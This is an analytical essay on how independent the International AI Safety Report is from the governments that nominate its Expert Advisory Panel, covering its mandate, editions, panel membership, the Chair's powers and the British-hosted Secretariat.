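# Independence of the International AI Safety Report from the governments that nominate its advisers

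## The report, its commission and its editions

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage them. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as its Chair. Researchers write the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. An interim report came out in May 2024, followed by two full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the full editions.

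### What kind of document it is

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". This includes a language model that drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, but not a chess engine, which does only one thing. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) used nearly the same definition and restricted the analysis to the most advanced systems of the day and more capable ones that might follow. Official documents from 2023 use "frontier AI" for roughly this top tier of models.

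A scientific assessment is a review of existing research. Its writers judge how strong the evidence on a question is and set out what it supports, where it is thin and where researchers disagree. In the founding statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (November 2023), the UK government said the Report would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material" and identify priorities for further research. The Canadian news outlet The Logic called the interim report "the world's highest-stakes literature review".

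Bengio and colleagues argue that governments have reason to want a literature review because they face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A review can't remove the dilemma, but it can show ministers which risks already have documented harms and which remain more speculative.

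The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that the AI news site Transformer published on the day of the launch. Its three main chapters cover capabilities, risks and risk management. The risks fall into three groups: malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They don't advise governments on whether to require such safeguards by law.

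### The Bletchley mandate

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. The next day, they agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science. The founding statement lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union.

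The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants considered understanding of frontier AI fragmented and incomplete, and saw an urgent need for "a shared international consensus" on its capabilities and risks. They differed on which risks should come first. Misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were seen as particularly pressing, but some participants suggested that wider social effects might also pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

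The countries at the summit agreed to support a report and "welcomed the UK's initiative" to deliver one. The British science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned Bengio. Britain also promised to provide the Secretariat, the staff who support the Chair and the panel. Much of the later argument about independence depends on the difference between the report's international mandate and its British commission.

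The founding statement also set terms that have largely held since. A group of leading AI academics would support the Chair, and a panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partner countries would advise on the work. The Report would have a narrow scope, informing domestic and international policy without making policy or regulatory recommendations. It would come out before the next summit.

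Bengio was an unsurprising choice on scientific grounds. He had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The Logic also describes him as an adviser to the Canadian and British governments. Such ties are common among senior scientists and prove nothing about the text he oversaw, but they suggest that the commissioning government picked someone it already knew.

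The project has changed its name twice. At Bletchley it was the "State of the Science" Report. On 1 February 2024, in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. On the same day they announced the members of the panel and published a set of "principles and procedures", the 2024 rules. A slightly rearranged version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, was in use by the time of the interim report and survives as the subtitle of the January 2025 edition, the first to bear the present title. (The British government's web pages from February 2024 now have the newest name in their headings, which makes the order easy to get wrong.)

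### Editions and updates

The British government at first planned two publications, one with initial findings for the Korean summit in spring 2024 and another to coincide with talks in France. The interim report reached the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio credited over 70 experts with contributing to it, including 32 panel members and 26 senior advisers. He added that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

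The first full edition, with 96 contributors, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its list of contributors shows that governments and international organisations nominated only the panel, which had 33 members, about a third of the total. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, wrongly, or at least loosely, describes all 96 as nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If that were true, the writers would also have owed their places to governments, and the case for calling the Report independent would be much weaker.

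Work on the text of this edition ended on 5 December 2024. After that, but before publication, the American company OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front to report these results, and admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of those tests was out of reach.

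The Key Updates exist because the field moves too fast for one annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* when they launched the first update. The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the bibliography of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) dates it to 15 October 2025. Bengio called it a bridge to the next full edition in the International AI Safety Report's press release. The second update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

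That November update lists 68 co-authors alongside Bengio, including panel members such as Yi Zeng, China's nominee, and Juha Heikkilä, the EU's. Large scientific collaborations grant authorship generously, so the listing doesn't prove that either man drafted any of the text, but it does make the distinction between the report's advisers and its writers less clear.

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. It had over 100 contributors, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), and more than 30 of them formed the writing team. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member; the United States was no longer among the nations.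 The edition also had a narrower scope than its predecessor.

No third edition or 2026 Key Update had come to light by early October 2026, nor had any announcement of one. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that Australia's Department of Industry last revised in June 2026, still treats the February edition as current. A new publication may not be due yet, since the 2025 updates came out in mid-October and late November, and all three of the longer reports were timed for a summit. Bengio has meanwhile taken on a second assessment as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported.

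### Why its independence is in question

Governments have to trust the Report enough to use it. If officials in Beijing or Brasília came to think that a British ministry or a group of worried scientists with a cause to promote had written it, they could ignore it. The obvious remedy is to let governments nominate advisers and show those advisers the drafts. But if governments end up controlling the text, their trust in it means very little, because the Report would contain what they had already agreed to hear.

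When the British government unveiled the panel in February 2024, Bengio said of the report that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". But a year later, in his foreword to the first full edition, he wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it. The earlier remark comes from a press release and may be little more than diplomatic courtesy. The two remarks are compatible only if having a hand in the writing means sending comments that the writers are free to reject. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 procedure that way, saying that the writing team considers reviewers' feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate".

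Expert independence and government involvement both help to promote the Report. The Australian department says that independent experts wrote it and, a sentence or two later, names Australia's representative on the panel. Some evidence also suggests that the Report is used outside governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research priorities from a conference of scientists, companies and officials, draws many of its proposals from the Report. But Bengio sits on that project's steering committee, so this is weak evidence that outsiders trust his work.

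The word "independent" covers at least four separate questions here, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

- Who picks the people? The British government picked the Chair, governments and international organisations nominate the panel, and the Chair appoints the writers.
- Who sets the scope? A report can be perfectly candid about every subject it covers and still leave out the subjects that would embarrass somebody. The Bletchley governments set the original limits, including the ban on policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition narrowed the range of risks after what Bengio calls "extensive consultation".
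- Who decides the words? Both full editions contain a statement that the experts writing them, under the Chair's leadership, had full discretion over the content.
- Who can block publication? In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the British government named as an inspiration for the 2024 rules, governments approve the summaries line by line, so an objection from one of them can hold up a sentence. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the notice that accompanies the 2024 rules, describes a softer arrangement. Contributors should work towards a consensus, and where differences persist the Report can note the dissenting views.

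A report could do well on the last two questions and badly on the first two. Its writers could have complete freedom over their sentences and still work within limits that governments set, under a Chair whom a government chose.

On a favourable reading, this design secures a scientific consensus based on the evidence. Researchers write the report, while nominees from some 30 governments catch errors and parochial assumptions. A government that dislikes a finding can register its dissent but cannot delete the finding. On a less favourable reading, the design pushes the text towards statements to which no participating government objects. This could happen without any veto. The Chair needs governments to keep nominating people and the British government to keep paying for the Secretariat. Writers who know that officials will read every draft may also soften a sentence before anyone asks them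 to.

The two readings are hard to tell apart from the text alone because both predict caution. In the second full edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That could be an honest summary of a divided field, since contributors to the first full edition stated openly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But it is also a statement that no government could object to. The absence of policy advice doesn't help distinguish the two readings either, because the mandate ruled out such advice from the beginning.

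The word "consensus" adds to the confusion. In the summit documents it means agreement among countries, but in the foreword that British and French ministers wrote for the January 2025 edition, "global scientific consensus" means agreement among researchers. One kind of agreement can exist without the other. Better evidence of the report's independence would come from passages on which researchers broadly agree but at least one government has a reason to object, or from drafts that changed after the panel had read them.

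## How governments choose the advisory panel

Under the 2024 rules, each government chooses one member of the panel. The panel is the only group of experts on the project that Bengio doesn't choose.

### Who gets a seat

The countries that nominate panel members come from the guest list of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The 2024 rules, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), provide for 31 nominees from the nations "present" at the summit (a figure that must include the EU) and one from the United Nations. The UK government's list of members, updated on 4 July 2025, described the countries as the 30 "invited" to the summit. Under either wording, Britain, as the host, determined in 2023 which governments could later nominate. The OECD joined later. It had no member on the panel listed in May 2024 in *International Scientific Report on the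 Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), but had one by January 2025.

The Secretariat then forms the panel by "working closely with the appropriate nations". Each government names one person, and the rules contain no test of expertise. Governments have sent both professors of machine learning and departmental lawyers. The rules include no procedure for Bengio or the Secretariat to reject a nominee. They are stricter about writers, whom Bengio must choose from a range of backgrounds and fields.

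The 2024 rules do not call for panel members to speak for themselves rather than for their governments. By contrast, the European Commission appoints members of the EU's scientific panel on AI in a personal capacity and publishes their declarations of interest. The 2024 rules include a general principle that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the British list of July 2025 gives only each member's name and job.

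Under the rules, membership "should be reevaluated after each AI Safety Summit", but they do not specify who does this or by what standard. The panel has been stable. Of the 32 members named in the February 2026 edition, 25 were already on the panel in May 2024. The reviews have added one organisation, the OECD, and no countries.

It is also unclear which rules governed nominations for the 2026 panel. The 2024 rules cover only the interim and full versions of the first report, and call for a revision before any further report. The UK government's web page for the rules lists only one update since February 2024, which concerned the list of members. Governments therefore either nominated the 2026 panel under the 2024 rules or used newer ones that the UK hasn't posted on that page.

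Members comment on drafts and meet at least twice while each Report is being prepared, with Bengio as chair. According to the July 2025 list, they also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This duty makes sense as a way to get the Report read, but it is in slight tension with reviewing, because someone who will have to present a text to ministers at home has a reason to want one they will like.

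### How many countries nominate

Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries and three organisations for the 2026 edition, which makes 32 nominees. The edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", and the press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report uses nearly the same words. The phrase is correct, but shortening it to "over 30 countries" would make it wrong.

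The UK government overstated the number of supporting countries at the start of *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, its release on the interim report, where it claimed the support of "over 30 nations" in addition to the EU and the UN. It gave the correct number, 30, further down. Its page for the January 2025 edition gives the correct total of 33 countries and organisations combined.

Bengio still counted 30 countries in the Key Update of November 2025. By February 2026, the United States was no longer on the list. A reader who sees "over 30" in 2026 would not notice the change, because the combined total fell only from 33 to 32.

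### Whom the members work for

The July 2025 list gives every member's job title, so anyone can repeat the following count. It has 33 seats, 31 of them filled. The list describes South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee as technical adviser to the "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", but that is the Nigerian member's job, evidently copied into the wrong row. The January 2025 edition lists Lee at the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering of Seoul National University.

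This section classifies members by their post on the list. Members count as officials or advisers if they hold a post in a ministry, an agency that makes or carries out government policy, or an international organisation, or if their job is to advise a government. Members at universities and research institutes form a separate group, even when the state funds the institution. Bodies that fall in between, such as a research funding agency or a policy council's research staff, have their own row so that readers can add them to either group.

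| Type of post | Seats in July 2025 | May 2024 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and government advisers | Canada, EU, France, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, UN, US | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Doubtful | Indonesia, Ireland, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain | 9 | 7 | 8 |
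| Private firms | Japan, Mexico | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Employer unknown | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vacant | Australia, Philippines | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In July 2025, 17 of the 31 sitting members (55%) clearly worked for or advised a government or an international organisation. Another five were doubtful cases, and including them all would raise the figure to 22 (71%). The closest to qualifying was Haroon Sheikh, a senior research fellow at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy. The three international organisations raise the share somewhat because they all sent their own staff. Of the 28 countries with a sitting member, half had sent someone who was clearly an official or adviser.

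The 2026 column is less certain because Bengio and colleagues name the panel members among the edition's authors without giving their countries or employers. Twenty-eight of the 32 members were on the July 2025 list and are counted on the assumption that they kept their jobs. Of the four new members, Ireland's advises her government and Australia's works at a public research body. The Philippine member is classed as doubtful, for reasons given below. The fourth, Jonathan Collas, must by elimination be France's nominee and is unclassified.

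The share of officials has barely changed in two years, and one of the shifts in the table comes from a change in how the same person was listed. Andrea Monti, Italy's member throughout, was listed under the University of Chieti-Pescara in May 2024 and as legal expert to an undersecretary in the prime minister's office in January 2025. Job titles indicate only roughly who a member answers to.

The label "official" is also a crude measure of what a member knows. Guillaume Avrin, France's member until at least July 2025, counts as one because he worked in the economy ministry. When the French government (2023) made him national coordinator for AI, it said he had a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience and had run the AI department of the national metrology laboratory. There he had worked out principles for evaluating intelligent machines, a central subject of the Report. Canada, New Zealand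 and Britain sent chief science advisers. The members from Türkiye and the United States held less technical posts, as a ministry's director general for EU and foreign relations and a deputy general counsel.

### Seats that changed hands

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held the American seat in May 2024 and January 2025. By July 2025, under a new president, it had passed to Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. In February 2026, the panel had no American seat.

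Britain's current panel member is closer to the people who run the project than his predecessor was. Dame Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser to the whole government, held the seat for the interim report. Her replacement, Chris Johnson, is chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that commissioned the Report and has other roles in it.

The Philippine seat seems to have gone from business to government. Dominic Ligot of the company CirroLytix held it until at least January 2025, and after a vacancy it went to Leandro Angelo Aguirre, a lawyer. In spring 2025 Newsbytes.PH, a Philippine technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said Aguirre was about to become an undersecretary in the country's department of information and communications technology. He had just finished a term as deputy commissioner of the privacy regulator. The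 appointment had not been officially announced at that point, so the table lists him as doubtful.

Ireland went from a research funder to a scientist with a formal advisory post. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of the state agency Research Ireland, gave way to Aoife McLysaght, a professor of genetics at Trinity College Dublin and the Government Science Advisor. According to the Irish government's *Minister O’Donovan welcomes the appointment of Government Science Advisor*, the selection committee for that post looked for an internationally recognised scientific background. So a government can apply a test of expertise even though the 2024 rules don't ask for one. (Genetics is of course not machine learning, though it's a useful background for the chapter on biological weapons.)

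Four of the 15 seats held by officials in May 2024 had a different occupant or none by February 2026, compared with one of the nine held by researchers. The research seat was Australia's, where Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO replaced Bronwyn Fox, according to Australia's Department of Industry. Officials' seats might change hands more often because officials move on with governments and postings, but these numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

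### How members describe the job

Seoighe has been unusually open about what he did. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described himself as a conduit between the Report and Ireland's AI experts. He named three of them: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. On this account, the panel member need not be the expert, because a well-connected official can pass a draft to the right people and bring back their comments. Such an official may do this better than a professor who knows only one part of the field.

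Seoighe also gave the example of Irish experts who wanted the Report to cover AI's effect on fundamental human rights. Ireland flagged objections to earlier drafts on this point, and he said "the team in the UK" dealt with them in later versions. The objection seems to have started with researchers and reached the writers as Ireland's, so outsiders can't separate the scientists' view from the country's. Seoighe added that Leavy had joined the core writing group. Bengio's contributor list names her as a senior adviser instead, but either role gave an Irish expert her own place in the project.

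Seoighe sounded more like an advocate for the Report before its interim version came out. In Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he called the Report crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate AI and promised policymakers "broad" guidance. By January 2025 he was stressing that it doesn't tell policymakers what to do. Both interviews are what one would expect, since his job includes promoting the findings at home.

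Bengio's description of the panel has become narrower. In the interim report he thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft". In the Key Update of October 2025 he wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the November update and the 2026 edition repeat that sentence. Ireland's request about human rights would be hard to describe as technical feedback. The panel's role may have shrunk after January 2025. Or the sentence may exist mainly to protect members whose governments don't want to be seen endorsing anything, since the next one states that the panel backs no particular policy or regulatory approach.

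### The case for and against officials

The argument for seating officials on the panel is mostly that they can help the Report reach and influence governments after publication. A member who works in a ministry knows which colleagues need the chapter on cyberattacks and can give it to them. It's also awkward for a government to dismiss the Report as foreign or alarmist when its own nominee read the drafts and had the chance to object. A panel of independent academics would give the Report less of this protection. The July 2025 duty to promote the findings also makes much more sense for a chief science adviser than for a professor with no access to a minister.

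One concern is that governments may tell their nominees what to say. An official who comments on a draft about state-backed hacking, for example, will usually have cleared the comments with colleagues, and colleagues may have supplied them. No published account shows a government instructing its nominee to get a finding weakened, but the 2024 rules don't forbid such instructions. When Seoighe recalled that Ireland had raised objections, he didn't seem to find it odd for a country to have a view on a draft.

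Replacing officials with academics would increase the panel's independence less than it might seem, because governments also choose which academics to send. China's member, Yi Zeng, is counted as a researcher in the table, but he is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. He may be no freer to criticise his government's position than Canada's chief science adviser is to criticise hers.

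A cleaner solution would be to separate scientific advice from political representation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission on the design of the UN panel, proposed that an expert committee draft the annual report and a separate advisory council then review it. The council could add footnotes, in order to "balance scientific independence with political legitimacy". Readers would know which body a remark came from. The Report's panel includes both government lawyers and computer scientists under the same title, so a comment can reach the writers without anyone establishing whether it is a scientific correction or a national position.

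Officials hold at least half of the panel's seats. If members had to approve the text, the report could not claim to be scientifically independent. Because they only advise, the harm is limited to whatever pressure the writers feel. On balance, the mixed panel looks defensible. However, the rules do not say whether members speak for themselves, and that omission seems unjustified, especially since one more sentence would fix it.

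### Countries without a seat

In 2026, IISD, a Canadian policy institute, still described the panel as drawn from the countries that took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit. In eolas Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), an Irish speaker says with pride that Ireland was "one of only six" to be invited. That must mean six EU members, and six do have their own seats on the panel: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 are represented only by the EU's nominee, an adviser in the European AI Office.

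Twenty-nine countries have nominees on the panel, which leaves 164 of the UN's 193 member states without one of their own. Of these, 21 belong to the EU and another five, including the United States and Norway, belong to the OECD; both organisations have a nominee. The other 138 are connected to the panel only through Amandeep Gill, a senior UN official who is not a delegate of its members. Ten of the panel's 32 seats are European, counting those of the EU, Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda hold Africa's three seats. South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Russia have none, although IISD lists all five among the countries with experts on the UN scientific panel, whose members the General Assembly appoints on the Secretary-General's proposal.

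This gap is probably tolerable for the science, because Bengio can recruit writers and senior advisers from anywhere and outside organisations also review the drafts. But many of the reviewers also come from countries with seats on the panel. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank AI Forum New Zealand, the Israel Democracy Institute, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences and the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association, among others. Panel members may well have suggested some of these organisations. If so, a seat gives a country more than one reader of the drafts.

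The gap is more serious for legitimacy, and it weakens the main argument for having officials on the panel. If governments trust the Report more because their own nominee has read the drafts, most governments lack that reason to trust it. A minister in South Africa or Pakistan receives the finished text at the same time as the public, and the project's membership still follows a guest list that Britain drew up in 2023.

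## The chair, the writers and the British secretariat

Panel members only advise. Under the 2024 rules, which the UK government published, Bengio, as Chair, makes the final decision on the Report's scope, on who joins the writing group and on the content, "including wording in the final version". He also has "ultimate responsibility" for the Report. If panel members can't agree on a point, he decides it, though a member who still objects can have a differing view printed. No government, including Britain's, has a formal right to overrule him on the text.

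### A powerful post without a term of office

The rules contain no procedure for appointing or removing a Chair and set no term of office. Britain chose Bengio in 2023. In January 2025, the UK government announced in a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that he would stay on "for 2025". He still held the post when the second full edition came out in February 2026. A government that disliked his drafts couldn't rewrite them, but in principle somebody could decline to renew him, though it is unclear who. On its web page for Bengio's first full edition, the British government wrote that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat. It mentioned his extension in the same sentence without explaining who had approved it.

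Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) criticised this arrangement in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper that grew out of a workshop by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. They wrote that the British government had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the Chair full editorial control. The government's page for the January 2025 edition, however, describes the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both could be true if British officials wrote the rules and the panel accepted them. But the government published the rules on the day it announced the panel's members, so they can't have had long to negotiate as a group.

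Pouget and colleagues called limitations of this sort "inevitable compromises" in a new project and didn't ask for a weaker Chair. They wanted independent scientists to keep leading the annual assessments of advanced AI because, they argued, policymakers who take part in drafting can slow the work down and dilute its findings. They would leave heavy government involvement to a separate UN report.

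The criticism also comes from people close to the project. Co-author Kwan Yee Ng has written for all three of the longer reports. A Claire Dennis, presumably the paper's joint lead author, worked in the Secretariat for the January 2025 edition. Insiders know the process well but aren't the people most likely to object to Bengio.

### Rules for one report only

The Chair's authority has a weaker written basis than it first appears, because the 2024 rules that grant it cover only the first report. A sentence partway through the rules limits everything after it to that report, including the Chair's final say, the appointment of writers, the panel, the Secretariat's duties and the option of a dissent note. The general principles, which include objectivity, policy neutrality and openness about contributors' interests, come before that sentence and are not limited by it.

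No revised version of the rules has come to light, although they were due for review before any further report.

The evidence for the later publications' independence therefore comes from their own statements. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues repeat the statement about the writers' "full discretion", and the disclaimer gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for a text he has overseen throughout. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had used the same wording, which comes almost verbatim from the 2024 rules.

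Everyone seems to have carried on as before, as committees normally do until there is a dispute. A sentence at the front of a finished report describes how people worked on it, but doesn't give anyone rights in advance. If a panel member wanted a dissent note in the next edition, or a government disputed Bengio's final say, neither the member nor Bengio could point to a published rule that clearly applied.

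The rules also give the Chair alone the final decision on wording, whereas the editions credit the writers "collectively" or "jointly". This matters only if they disagree. If Bengio and his writers disagreed about, say, how likely people are to lose control of AI, he could impose his view under the rules, and readers would assume that the team had reached it together.

So far, Bengio has had a separate place for his own remarks. He put a Chair's note at the end of the interim report and opened the January 2025 edition with a note on OpenAI's o3. This is a good practice, though no rule requires it.

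### Whom the Chair picks

The rules call for writers from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" and for a process that includes "a breadth of views". The Chair also appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers and review the draft. The Secretariat handles recruitment and advises the Chair on which writers to choose, so British officials have some influence on the team, but the Chair makes the decision.

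In 2024 Bengio said his senior advisers had "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". The list of advisers partly supports this. The advisers to both full editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. They also include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. He and Sayash Kapoor, who was on the writing team for both editions, argue that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and that fear of superintelligence is a poor basis for policy.

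However, the list includes fewer independent sceptics than it appears to. Two of the best known, Narayanan and Kapoor, belong to the same research centre and usually write together. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* identifies Narayanan as the director of the centre, which is at the university, and Kapoor as a doctoral candidate there.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has dismissed existential fears about AI, isn't listed as a contributor to any of the three longer reports. This may be because he worked for Meta during most of this period, and none of the writers or senior advisers is a serving employee of a large AI company.

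The writing team has changed more than the advisers have. Of its 33 members in 2026, only 13 had written for the previous edition. By a rough count of employers, eight of the 33 worked at organisations that specialise in the risks or governance of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, Forethought and SaferAI, up from four of 30 in January 2025. Those who left include Deborah Raji, known for audits that exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who has measured the energy used to train language models.

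The narrower scope is the obvious explanation, since the 2026 edition no longer covers bias or environmental impacts. But the Chair has the final say on both scope and writers, and once he drops a subject, its specialists are less likely to be there when the team discusses what to cover next. The senior advisers provide some continuity, as 23 of the 24 in 2026 had also served on the previous edition.

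The first report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, worked at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. Its lead writer, Daniel Privitera, came from the KIRA Center, a think tank. Both then helped plan the second report as advisers to the Chair. The second report's new lead writers are Carina Prunkl, who works at Inria, the French computer science institute, and Stephen Clare, who has no listed employer.

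### What the Secretariat does with comments

Under the 2024 rules, the Secretariat convenes the panel, collates members' comments on the drafts and coordinates the edits. The writers and the Chair decide which comments to adopt. Collating is clerical work, but it leaves room for judgement. Suppose three members think a passage on state-backed hacking overstates the evidence, while two others find it too mild. The Secretariat has to decide whether to pass on all five comments in full or a single line saying that members disagreed. The Report doesn't print the comments alongside the text, so readers can't check how much of them was kept.

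The Secretariat should also advise the Chair "on making the report suitable for a policy audience". This could mean suggesting shorter sentences and fewer acronyms, but it could also mean warning a scientist that a particular phrase will annoy ministers.

Britain's position is awkward because the UK AI Security Institute, which houses most of the Secretariat, belongs to the same department as Chris Johnson, Britain's panel member in 2025. Officials at the institute therefore collated comments from a senior colleague. The institute also tests AI models and publishes research, so the Report assesses a field in which its host is active. In the interim report, the Secretariat thanked five British organisations for their comments and support, including the institute that hosted it. Later editions had a much wider set of outside reviewers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, in January 2025,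 the Chinese company Zhipu.

The rest of the staff come from Mila, as the lists of contributors show.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat members from the UK institute | unnamed | 8 | 9 |
| Secretariat members from Mila | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Countries whose ministers wrote forewords | Britain, South Korea | Britain, France | Britain, India |
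| Owner of the copyright | the Crown | the Crown | the Crown |

The Secretariat has become less British since January 2025, but only because the Chair's institute now supplies more of its staff. No third organisation provides staff who are independent of both the sponsor and the Chair.

### Money, copyright and forewords

The January 2025 press release credits the science department with "operational support". No budget for the Report has been found, and the lists of contributors don't show who pays the Mila staff or whether the writers receive fees. This would be useful to know, because a government that provides most of the money has influence even if it never edits the text, since it can end the project by withdrawing its funding.

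Britain has promised to provide the Secretariat until "a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The Secretariat was still in the UK institute when the second full edition was published. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had suggested three possible hosts. The network of national AI safety institutes was a logical successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership is exclusive. The International Science Council had less geopolitical baggage but weaker funding. Moving to any of them would reduce the dependence on Britain, but none would obviously be better at publishing a 200-page report on time.

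Crown copyright gives Britain less control over the Report than the term suggests. The Crown publishes it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text if they acknowledge the source, so Britain couldn't suppress a published finding. The January 2025 edition is numbered 2025/001 in the science department's research series, like an in-house study, but the Report has moved from the government's website to its own.

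The forewords are a more visible sign of sponsorship. A British minister has written or co-written one for each of the longer reports, alongside a minister from the country hosting the next summit. The ministers use them to make political statements. In Bengio's first full edition, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A year later, Kanishka Narayan used his foreword to affirm Britain's commitment to the AI Security Institute. A hurried reader could easily mistake a minister's enthusiasm for the scientists' conclusion.

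### How far to believe the promise of independence

Bengio's main answer to worries about Britain is that its government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. He first wrote this in the foreword to the interim report and repeated it word for word in January 2025. His 2026 foreword omits the sentence, but that edition's statement about "full discretion" means much the same thing.

The British government has gone further and claimed that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition. Taken literally, this can't be right. According to the same web page, the Chair and the writers considered feedback from civil society and industry and "included it where needed". Officials on the panel also commented. Reviewers influence the content when their comments change it, which is a normal part of review. The government presumably meant that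 no company or government controlled the content.

That weaker claim is credible. The 2024 rules gave the Chair the final say, and Bengio announced the agreement in print a page or so before a British minister's foreword. If officials had overruled him, he could have resigned and explained why, and the resignation of a Turing Award winner would have embarrassed the government far more than an unwelcome paragraph. His reputation therefore probably protects the text better than the rules do. There is no public example of a British official forcing a change to a finding, but private pressure would leave no public trace, and Bengio has his own reasons to present the Report as independent.

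The disadvantage is that this protection depends on Bengio himself. A less famous successor with the same powers would find it harder to resist a minister. And the more the Report relies on Bengio to keep it independent of governments, the more his own views matter.

### Bengio as Chair and as campaigner

Bengio had a public position on AI risk before he became Chair. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In its release on the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair describes him as Scientific Director of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. He therefore has a professional stake in one of the Report's central questions, how well existing safeguards work, because an organisation that develops alternatives has a stronger case for support if those safeguards work badly.

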